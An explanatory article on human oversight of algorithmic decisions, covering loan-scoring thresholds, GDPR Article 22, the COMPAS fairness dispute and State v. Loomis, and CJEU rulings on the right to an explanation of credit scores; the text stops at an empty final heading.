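# Human roles and judgement in algorithmic decision-making systems

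## What an algorithmic decision is and where people take part in it

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that is partly based on a score, ranking or recommendation from software. Banks use such software to grant or refuse credit, courts to inform bail decisions, welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate, employers to sort applicants, and hospitals to plan medical follow-up. The software may be a checklist with points for each answer or a large neural network. People usually still have some role in the outcome. Lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists have long argued about how large that role should be and what it is good for.

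Solely automated decisions are a narrower legal category within this broad class. An organisation takes them with no meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when the person reviewing the decision has the knowledge, information, time and authority to reach a different result. European data protection law restricts solely automated decisions and puts most of the duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to decide about people. The developer that built the system may be a different company.

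### One loan application

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reduces the process to three steps: an organisation collects data, a model turns the data into a score, and a threshold turns the score into an outcome. Suppose someone applies on a bank's website to borrow €10,000. The form asks for income, rent and existing debts, and the bank adds a file from a credit bureau. Seconds later the model returns an 18 percent chance of default, which is above the bank's threshold, and the website displays a refusal. Nobody at the bank has read the application, but people had already decided most of what would happen to it, some of them years earlier.

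Someone has to decide what a lending model should predict. One bank may define default as three missed payments in the first two years, while another counts only debts it has written off. A bank could instead predict profit, and then a customer who always pays late, with fees, would be a good prospect rather than a bad one.

Somebody also chose the records of past loans that the developer fits the model to. These records show repayment only for applicants whom earlier loan officers approved, so if those officers wrongly refused some kind of applicant, the records contain little evidence of the mistake. It also matters whether the chosen years fall before or after a recession, and which fields are included, since a postcode can stand in for ethnicity.

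The threshold is the score at which the person's treatment changes, and data alone can't determine it. Suppose the bank earns €1,000 on a loan that the customer repays and loses €5,000 on one that goes bad. If *p* is the chance of default, the expected gain is (1 − *p*) × 1,000 − *p* × 5,000, which is positive only while *p* is below 1,000/6,000, or about 16.7 percent. The bank therefore refuses the applicant at 18 percent. If better debt collection cuts the loss on a bad loan to €4,000, the break-even point rises to 1,000/5,000, or 20 percent, and the same applicant with the same score gets the loan. This calculation counts only the bank's own gains and losses. Managers decide whether to include the harm that a refusal or an unpayable debt would do to the applicant, and they are making that decision even if they simply leave it out.

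The bank decides how people take part after the software produces a score. It may send a loan officer every case, only the refusals, or only cases with scores in a certain range, such as 14 to 20 percent. It also decides whether the officer sees the payslips or just the score, and whether she has time to telephone the applicant. Departing from the software's recommendation is called an override, and the bank decides whether overrides count for or against her.

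After a decision is made, someone must hear complaints about it. The European Commission's guidance page for companies, *Are there restrictions on the use of automated decision-making?*, gives the example of an online bank. Unless the decision is based on a specific law, the bank must tell the applicant about the logic involved, the possible consequences, and the rights to human intervention and to contest the result, and must have a procedure for contesting it.

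Finally, someone may audit the whole process by comparing refusal rates between groups or checking how many approved borrowers defaulted. Like the developer, the auditor has records of which loans went bad but not of which rejected applicants would have repaid. Appeals are one of the few ways to discover these mistaken refusals, so the bank has a reason to read them even when the law does not require it.

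### In the loop, on the loop, and further back

Writers on automation describe these people as "in the loop" or "on the loop", often without saying which loop they mean. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead distinguish the two roles by a causal test. A person is in the loop if the system cannot produce a decision without her contribution, and on the loop if it produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them. They call the first a gate and the second a switch.

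Some systems act only if a person approves, while others act unless a person vetoes the decision within a limited time. In one bank, a loan refusal goes out when the loan officer clicks "confirm". In another, it goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it. These arrangements can look the same on an ordinary day, because both officers see the same screen and may depart from the system's recommendation equally rarely. But if both fall ill, the first bank sends no refusals and the second sends all of them. Baum and Laux note that a well-known scale of automation treats the two arrangements as neighbouring steps, although the human's causal role changes completely between them.

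The head of credit risk sets the system's aim and threshold and reads the monthly totals, but never handles an individual file. Baum and Laux count this as a form of being on the loop, and they divide it into periodic review after the fact and limits set in advance. The role deserves separate treatment because she can change the outcome for next month's applicants but not for today's. A reviewer looks at an individual case, before or after the output takes effect, while an overseer watches the system as a whole and can intervene or stop it without deciding every case.

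Appeals are hard to place in Baum and Laux's scheme. The person who hears an appeal corrects an individual decision, as someone on the loop does, but only after the refusal has taken effect. At that stage, the scheme's periodic reviewer can only change future decisions. The classification depends largely on where one says the process ends, and Baum and Laux concede that their categories shift with that choice. If a bank approves loans automatically but requires an officer to sign refusals, the officer is in the loop for refusals and out of it for approvals.

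We can also infer little about the quality of a person's judgement from their position in the chain. An officer who must confirm each refusal is in the loop by any definition, even if they confirm every one. One likely cause of confirming every refusal is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence available to the person shows it is wrong. The European Commission had already raised this concern during the drafting of a 1995 law, warning that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to computer results with "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character" (quoted in Bygrave, 2000, *Minding the machine*).

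Baum and Laux describe a subtler problem, using the example of a hospital doctor who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. Over months, her own sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow the system's predictions. She can still override an alert, but her grounds for doing so are no longer fully independent of the system. A loan officer who has seen ten thousand scores may be in the same position. Baum and Laux suggest adding a second overseer at another level of the organisation, and screens that show where the first overseer's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. Their paper is conceptual, so experiments are needed to find out how often this happens and whether the remedies help.

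### What people require of these decisions

Fairness means that decisions do not wrong people or groups. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) distinguishes individual fairness, where people with the same attributes get similar predictions, from group fairness, where demographic groups get outcomes in similar proportions. These and other measures can conflict, as the dispute over the COMPAS risk score showed.

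Intelligibility is the requirement that the people who use a system, and the people affected by it, can understand why the system gave its result. The European Union's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), contains a modest version of this requirement. Organisations must give people information in an "intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language".

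Openness means that outsiders such as journalists, researchers and the public should be able to learn that a system exists, how it works and how it performs. This differs from explaining a decision to the person it affects. A bank could explain every refusal to the applicant and publish nothing about its system, or publish its source code without helping applicants understand why they were refused.

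Diversity means variety among the people who build and check systems, in the data, and among the systems themselves. The last is easy to overlook, but if every lender in a country buys the same credit score, an applicant whose score is wrong cannot get a different one from another lender.

Accountability connects the other four to an identifiable person or body that must explain a decision, can be judged for it and bears consequences. Article 5 of the GDPR makes the organisation in charge of the data responsible for following the regulation's principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does, so missing records count against it.

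### Two kinds of reason for involving a person

One argument for involving people is that they improve the outcome. A reviewer may catch a mistyped income, or a pattern of refusals that looks like discrimination. Corrêa and her colleagues list this among the standard justifications for human oversight. They also list the standard objections, which are that reviewers rely on the system too much, have too little time, and know too little to challenge it. Researchers can test these claims by comparing the decisions of the software alone, the person alone, and the two together.

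The American psychologist Paul Meehl began that line of work in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl gathered between sixteen and twenty studies, depending on how strictly one counted, that compared the forecasts of trained professionals with those of a simple statistical rule. The forecasts covered outcomes such as success in training, reoffending on parole, and recovery from mental illness. In all but one study, the rule did about as well as the professionals or better. Meehl also supplied the classic argument for letting people override a formula. If it predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg, people should ignore the formula. However, people with the power to override will also use it in cases that only seem as clear as the broken leg. Meehl compared professionals with the rule, so his results do not settle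 how well professionals do when they already have the rule's answer, which is the usual arrangement today.

The other kind of argument is that a person is owed judgement by someone who can listen and answer for the result, regardless of how accurate the decisions are. Bygrave recounts that in 1990 the European Commission defended an early draft of its rule by citing the individual's interest in "participating in the making of decisions which are of importance to him". Bygrave goes further and suggests that being judged by a machine may, in some circumstances, insult a person's dignity seriously enough to matter legally.

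If a model were never wrong about who will default, accuracy would no longer be a reason to involve a person. The applicant may still want to tell somebody that the missed payments on her file date from the year her husband died, and to hear from somebody, in that person's own name, why the answer is no. Studies of accuracy cannot refute her claim to this, because it does not rest on accuracy. They can only estimate how many loans a reviewer would get wrong that the software would have got right.

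Some arguments that people put under the second heading don't belong there. Corrêa and her colleagues argue for human empathy using the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student and discovers that the student has an undiagnosed illness or younger siblings to care for. But much of what the teacher gains is information, and better information improves outcomes by anyone's measure. They also argue that people must be liable for decisions because software has no legal personality and cannot be. It follows that the software can't be blamed, but not that a human must look at each file, since the bank can answer for its refusals through a director who has never seen one. The remaining argument is that people have a claim to a hearing, and an officer who confirms every refusal without reading the file doesn't give them one.

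### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

France was the first country to write a rule on automated decisions. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), the final text of what became the data protection law of January 1978, prohibits basing a court decision that involves an assessment of human behaviour on an automated profile of the person. On this wording, a French judge could not have used such a profile even as one consideration among many. Administrative and private decisions that involve such an assessment may use a profile, but not as their only basis. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them, and a later article required the new data protection commission to keep a public list of processing systems and their purposes.

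Few countries copied the rule until the European Union took up the weaker tier in Article 15 of its 1995 data protection directive. Bygrave breaks the article into four conditions, all of which had to hold: there is a decision; it has legal or otherwise significant effects on the person; it is based solely on automated processing; and the data are used to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The weak point was the word "solely", because people write the programs and so no decision would qualify on a strict reading. Bygrave proposed that the article should cover any decision that nobody actively assesses, even if a person signs it. Courts and regulators have since had to decide what counts as solely automated, most visibly over Uber's suspensions of drivers. Bygrave also pointed out that member states could satisfy the article by giving people a right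 to object, which meant that the automated decision went ahead if nobody objected.

Article 22 of the GDPR replaced Article 15 and has applied since May 2018. Its first paragraph gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ..." that has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the right covers the applicant at 18 percent.

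An organisation may decide by software alone under three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to give their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Decisions made by software alone may use data on health, ethnicity and other sensitive matters only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law, and safeguards are required in both cases.

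Baum and Laux say that the first paragraph naturally reads as requiring a human in the loop. But once an exception applies, a human gets involved only if the applicant asks for one, after the software has already refused the application. The European Commission is stricter in its guidance, which includes a bank example where it tells the lender to review the decision before communicating it.

For lenders, the dispute is now over the meaning of "necessary". Under the same guidance, an automated decision is necessary only if there is no other way to achieve the goal, a test that a bank with loan officers might well fail. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening this test in its Digital Omnibus package. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the new Article 22 would set out when automated decisions are permitted, replacing the right not to be subject to them, and the contract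 exception would apply even where a human could have made the decision. The EU's data protection authorities object. According to the legal news service Lexgo, they want to keep a prohibition in principle, with defined exceptions, and to state explicitly that individuals can invoke it themselves. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to agree its own in February 2027. The 2016 text remains in force until the institutions reach an agreement.

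## The COMPAS risk score and the dispute over fairness

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk score that American courts, jails and prison services use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Northpointe, a private company now trading as equivant, developed it in 1998. By 2018 officials had scored more than a million people with it, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). In 2016 a news organisation and Northpointe studied the same defendants and reached opposite conclusions about whether the score was fair to Black people. Both had calculated correctly, and much of the later research on measuring fairness began as an attempt to explain how their conclusions could differ.

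### What the score predicts

COMPAS uses information from the defendant's criminal file and an interview (*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Supreme Court of Wisconsin, 2016). The questionnaire has 137 items. Two examples are whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail or prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs (*Understanding risk with FOTRES?*). Most items do not affect the risk score, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*. They measure needs, such as housing or addiction treatment. The company's guide for practitioners says that the risk scores rest largely on criminal history, but the company treats the exact weights as a trade secret.

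The software returns a number from 1 to 10 on each of several scales, including one for any new offence and one for violent offences. It labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The scores are deciles, so a 7 means that the defendant is in the seventh tenth of a comparison group ranked from lowest to highest estimated risk, not that the defendant has a 70 percent chance of reoffending.

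Officials use the same score for quite different decisions. In Broward County, Florida, they used it mainly to help decide whether to release or detain people before trial. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS in 2012 as its statewide tool for supervising and treating offenders, and judges there began to see the scores at sentencing too. In all these uses, a person makes the decision, at least formally. The Wisconsin department tells its staff to expect to disagree with the score in about 10 percent of cases and to override it when they do.

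### The Broward County records

The dispute began in May 2016, when ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, published its investigation *Machine Bias*. It opened by comparing Brisha Borden, a Black teenager with a high score, with Vernon Prater, an older white man with a low one. Two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

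Two cases prove little, but the reporters also had the county's records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains their method. Through a public records request, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. For the error rates, they used the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. They defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date, and counted any medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

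| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Medium or high score among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low score among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrest among those with a medium or high score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

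ProPublica based its case on racial differences in two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled higher risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than Black reoffenders to have received a low score. A gap remained when the reporters counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, with false positive rates of 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white ones. The reporters found errors in matching scores to criminal records in about 4 percent of a random sample of 400 cases, but errors on that scale could hardly produce a twofold difference.

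Northpointe defended COMPAS by citing the bottom row of the table. Among defendants labelled higher risk, about six in ten in each group were arrested again, so a judge could read the label in much the same way for everyone. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, checked this independently in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). She found that each score corresponded to roughly the same rate of reoffending in both groups, and that the company's claim held for thresholds of 4 and above. ProPublica had itself published the bottom row's figures, 63 and 59 percent. The two sides disagreed about which rows of the table measured fairness.

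COMPAS did less well by Northpointe's own standard when ProPublica compared women with men. Of the women with high scores in Broward County, 47.5 percent reoffended within two years, against 61.2 percent of the men, so the same label overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides in Broward County. The argument needs four quantities for each group:

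- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk.

Take a group of *N* people. There are *Np* reoffenders, and the tool correctly labels *Np*(1 − FNR) of them as high-risk. For every correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate. *N* cancels, which leaves

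FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only *p*/(1 − *p*) differs on the right side of the equation, so their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In both, 60 percent of its high-risk labels are correct (a PPV of 0.6) and it misses 40 percent of reoffenders (an FNR of 0.4). In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool labels 300 of them high-risk, so it must label 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. Since 500 people do not reoffend, the false positive rate is 40 percent. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool labels 180 of them high-risk and 300 people in total, 120 of them wrongly. Since 700 people do not reoffend, the false positive rate is about 17 percent. The group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate because, at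 the same PPV, more correct labels mean more wrong ones, and fewer people in that group do not reoffend.

Since the PPV and both error rates cannot all be equal across the two groups, Chouldechova considered which of them a developer could let differ. A developer could keep the PPV equal and equalise the false positive rates by missing more reoffenders in one group. In the Broward data, this would have meant giving low scores to about 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28 percent. The developer could instead equalise the false negative rates and accept unequal false positive rates. Or the developer could let the label mean different things in different groups, for instance by setting separate thresholds, which Chouldechova thought might be preferable in some cases. In the example above, setting the false negative rate at 40 percent and the false positive rate at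 25 percent for everyone would make a high-risk label right about 71 percent of the time in the first group and 51 percent in the second. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take the label less seriously for members of the second group.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores that are probabilities rather than just labels. It sets three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent risk reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who do not.

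The same numbers illustrate their proof. Let *x* be the average score of non-reoffenders in both groups, and *y* that of reoffenders. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of reoffenders in each group, so 500*x* + 500*y* = 500 in the first group and 700*x* + 300*y* = 300 in the second. The first equation gives *y* = 1 − *x*, and substituting this into the second gives 400*x* = 0. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the tool gives every reoffender a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

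The conflict therefore disappears only when prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and his colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The proof does not depend on software, so a parole board that used its own judgement to assign numerical risk estimates would face the same choice.

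### Which kind of fairness

People who want scores to be calibrated, meaning that a given score reflects the same risk in every group, argue that a judge knows the score but not what the defendant will go on to do. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a 7 meant a greater risk in one group than in another, judges would have a reason to consider race when reading it. But calibration isn't enough by itself. A tool that gave every defendant their group's average risk, say 50 percent in one group and 30 percent in the other, would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would judge each defendant by group membership alone.

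Equal error rates matter most to defendants who would not reoffend. Those in the group with the higher false positive rate run a greater risk of detention, and their future conduct does not explain the difference. Chouldechova tested whether longer criminal records account for the gap among Broward defendants who did not reoffend. The odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

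However, an error rate depends partly on who else is in the group. Suppose the police arrest another 300 harmless members of the first group in the example, and the tool scores all of them as low-risk. The false positive rate falls from 200 in 500, or 40 percent, to 200 in 800, or 25 percent. The tool is now fairer by this measure, although the 200 people wrongly scored as high-risk are no better off and 300 more harmless people have spent a night in jail. Equalising error rates also leads to more wrong releases or unnecessary detentions. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the size of this effect from the Broward data in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) and concluded that it can be large.

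The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues proposed in 2012 that a fair system treats similar individuals similarly. This standard has the advantage of protecting individuals rather than group averages, but someone has to define similarity for each task. Two men with four arrests each are alike on the COMPAS questionnaire, but they may not be alike if one of them lives on a street that the police patrol every night. Whoever writes the definition has to decide whether the patrols matter, and that decision settles most of the argument about fairness before the tool scores anyone.

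Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks all of these approaches are too narrow. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), he argues that the conflict seems inescapable because researchers examine only the prediction, leaving out the social conditions that made the base rates differ and what courts do with the score. A false positive may put a defendant in jail for months if the court detains people with high scores, but it costs the public a few dollars if the court sends them reminders and pays their bus fare to the hearing. Chouldechova's analysis also allows for this, since she treats a high score as harmful only where it brings a stricter penalty, and some supervision programmes use high scores to offer help.

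Green's argument is the most useful of these for a legislature, which can change the consequences of a score. It is less useful to a judge who must decide now whether to hold or release a defendant. Even under a less punitive policy, officials must still rank people when places in a treatment programme are scarce, and the same mathematical conflict between fairness measures then applies, though with less at stake.

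More data would not settle the choice among these positions, because the parties in 2016 already agreed on the data. Records can show how many people would be wrongly detained and how many crimes would not be prevented under each measure, but not how to weigh one harm against the other. People have to supply that weighting, as they do the bank's figure for the loss on a bad loan. Chouldechova cites estimates that wrongly treating a reoffender as safe is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as the opposite mistake. If it is *c* times as bad, a court that wants to minimise total harm should treat as high-risk anyone whose chance of reoffending exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). The threshold is then 28 percent for the lowest estimate and about 6 percent for a ratio of 15.

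The records are also weaker evidence than they appear because they show arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes in the latest national figures. If police catch offenders from one group more readily, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and every rate in the table above is off by an unknown amount.

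### Untrained people against the software

Both sides had assumed that the software predicts better than people. Julia Dressel, then an undergraduate at Dartmouth College, and the computer scientist Hany Farid tested this in 2018. They took 1,000 of the Broward defendants and recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read 50 short descriptions giving a defendant's sex, age, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether the person would reoffend within two years. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right.

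The participants were right 62 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. When the researchers pooled the answers about each defendant, the crowd's accuracy was 67 percent, not statistically different from that of COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also matched the accuracy of COMPAS with a formula that used only age and the number of prior convictions. The gaps between Black and white defendants also appeared in the human predictions, as one would expect from the theorem.

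The company objected that the researchers had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs and had not tested their models on an independent sample. The first point may well be true, but it is a weak defence of COMPAS, because people with no training did about as well on these cases, however many inputs it uses.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, gave a better reply in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy. Participants saw only a few facts, nearly all of them useful, and got immediate feedback. About half of the defendants reoffended, so participants did not have to predict a rare event. The researchers repeated the experiment with 645 people and four sets of cases, and varied each of these conditions.

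Under the original conditions, the researchers got nearly the original result, with people right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. The gap widened when they asked about violent crime, for which only 11 percent of the defendants had a new arrest. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, people with feedback 83 percent, and people without it only 60 percent. The researchers had repeatedly told participants the base rate, but those without feedback kept overestimating the risk.

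Anyone could reach the same 89 percent by predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime, so Lin and colleagues also compared how well people and tools ranked defendants by risk. In one set of cases, participants read descriptions with ten extra facts about matters such as work and drug use. The half of the defendants they considered riskiest included 58 percent of those who later went back to prison or jail, compared with 50 percent for a random half. The figure was 74 percent for the LSI-R, a rival of COMPAS, and 80 percent for the researchers' own statistical model. The extra facts hardly improved people's rankings but clearly improved the model's.

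Judges work in conditions closer to the harder versions of the experiment, because they read long files and seldom learn what became of the people they released. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could have judges record their own estimates of risk and later show them the results. This might correct their overestimates but would probably do less to improve how well they rank defendants by risk. Neither experiment used judges, and no participant saw the software's score before answering. Researchers have separately studied how judges in bail courts respond when they do see a score.

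### State v. Loomis

The leading American case on these scores began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included a COMPAS chart that showed high risk on all three scales. It also contained a warning that nobody should use the scores to decide how harsh a sentence to give or whether to send someone to prison. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision.

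Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process for three reasons. He could not check its accuracy, because the company would not reveal how it weighed the answers. The score described groups rather than him as an individual, and it took his sex into account. In July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments without a dissent.

On secrecy, the court said that Loomis could see his scores and correct the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as his 12 previous arrests. This is a limited check, because a defendant can confirm the number of arrests without learning how much they affected his score. On group data, the court agreed that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, but thought that a judge could allow for this by weighing the score with everything else. On sex, it reasoned that a tool that ignored the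 difference between men and women would misclassify both, and the Broward figures for women support this.

The court attached conditions. Judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must carry written warnings:

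- The company has kept the weights secret.
- The scores identify groups and not individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- The comparison group is national, nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need regular updating.
- The developer built it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

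The rule resembles the weaker tier of France's 1978 law, which covered officials and companies but not judges. Wisconsin relies on the judge as the safeguard, and the case gives some reason to doubt how well that works. The sentencing judge had not seen most of the warnings that the court considered necessary. The court upheld the sentence anyway, largely because the judge said afterwards that it "would have been exactly the same" without the score. Nobody can test that statement, and a judge who had relied on the score without noticing would say the same thing.

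Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. The distinction is hard to apply in a close case, where any factor a judge considers may in a sense decide the outcome. Justice Abrahamson made the more basic complaint that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, and when the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked, they got few answers. She would have required judges to set out on the record the strengths, weaknesses and relevance of any risk tool they consider. That would at least give an appeal court something to examine, though judges can't explain the weaknesses of a formula that its owner won't disclose.

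Risk scores remain part of American criminal justice in 2026. The First Step Act of 2018 requires federal prisons to score each prisoner's risk of reoffending, and the score affects whether the prisoner can use earned credits to leave early. But in 2020 California voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. The Broward figures describe scores from 2013 and 2014, so they can't show how well any current tool performs. To find that out, a court needs a new study of its own defendants, which Wisconsin did not have when Loomis was sentenced. A newer model may well make fewer mistakes, but unless it makes almost none, any court where base rates differ between groups of defendants must still choose which measure of fairness to give up.

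## European credit scoring and the right to an explanation

Eric Loomis never learned how COMPAS weighed his answers, because its developer kept the weights secret and the Wisconsin court allowed it to. Europeans have faced the same secrecy from credit bureaus, private companies that collect data on consumers and sell scores to banks, phone companies and online shops. Lawyers argued for years about whether European law let people demand an explanation of their scores. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has since ruled in two cases that they can.

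### The dispute over the text

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person who faces a solely automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The preamble also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached. But the preamble is not binding by itself, and the safeguards listed in Article 22 do not include an explanation.

In December 2016, Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the regulation did not give people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Lawmakers had considered such a right and left it out of the binding articles. On this reading, a bank has to explain how its system works in general, for instance that it looks at income and past debts, but not why it refused a particular applicant. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in 2017 that information is meaningful only if it helps people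 exercise their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. A general description of the system does little to help an applicant contest a refusal.

The practical question was whether a credit bureau could send the same letter to everyone who asked.

### SCHUFA

SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit bureau and holds data on more than 68 million people (Huertas, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). The case against it, which the CJEU (2023) decided in December of that year, began after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman known in the proceedings as OQ and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it refused to reveal which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information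 and that its clients made the decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint, and she then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA knew the scoring formula but said it made no decisions. If only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision, OQ could demand an explanation only from the bank, which could not give one because it did not know the formula.

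The CJEU closed the gap by reading "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability score. It held that Article 22 covers the score when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A bureau whose scores determine who gets a loan therefore needs one of the three exceptions: contract, consent or authorisation by law. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that German law authorised the scoring, because it regulated the use of scores but not their production.

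The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judgment doesn't settle how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. For example, it leaves open whether a score would still count if the bank's loan officers read the payslips of everyone with a failing score and approved one in five. Much of the later litigation has depended on this point.

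### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In the second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had found that she could not afford it. The bureau that ran the check, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then sent her information showing that she had very good credit. It said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain how someone with such good credit could fail the check.

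An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the bureau owed her more. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the bureau had already done enough, although it had told her nothing new. CK went to court again, and an expert appointed by the judges listed what she would need:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received for each factor
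- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the bureau to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether it had told her the truth.

In February 2025 the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The bureau must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data briefly and in plain language, however complex the calculation. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this duty, because most people could not follow them. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

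This largely vindicated Selbst and Powles, since the court derived the right from what people need to contest a decision. But the form of explanation the court suggested resembles one that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Chris Russell in 2017, after arguing that the law did not require explanations.

The court held that a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Loomis had no such procedure in Wisconsin. Under this ruling, Austria's general rule that trade secrets override the right of access was incompatible with the GDPR.

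In *Explaining credit scores*, the lawyer Katja Langenbucher and the economist Kevin Bauer (2025) argue that the judgment could do consumers a disservice. They point out that CK might not understand the formula, but an expert working for her could. They read the judgment as denying her access to the formula, which would leave such an expert with nothing to examine. That may be too pessimistic, because the court said only that a formula is not a sufficient explanation, and a judge who has received the formula can still pass it on. However, CK depends on a judge or an official to find out whether the bureau's plain-language account is true.

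### What followed in Austria and Germany

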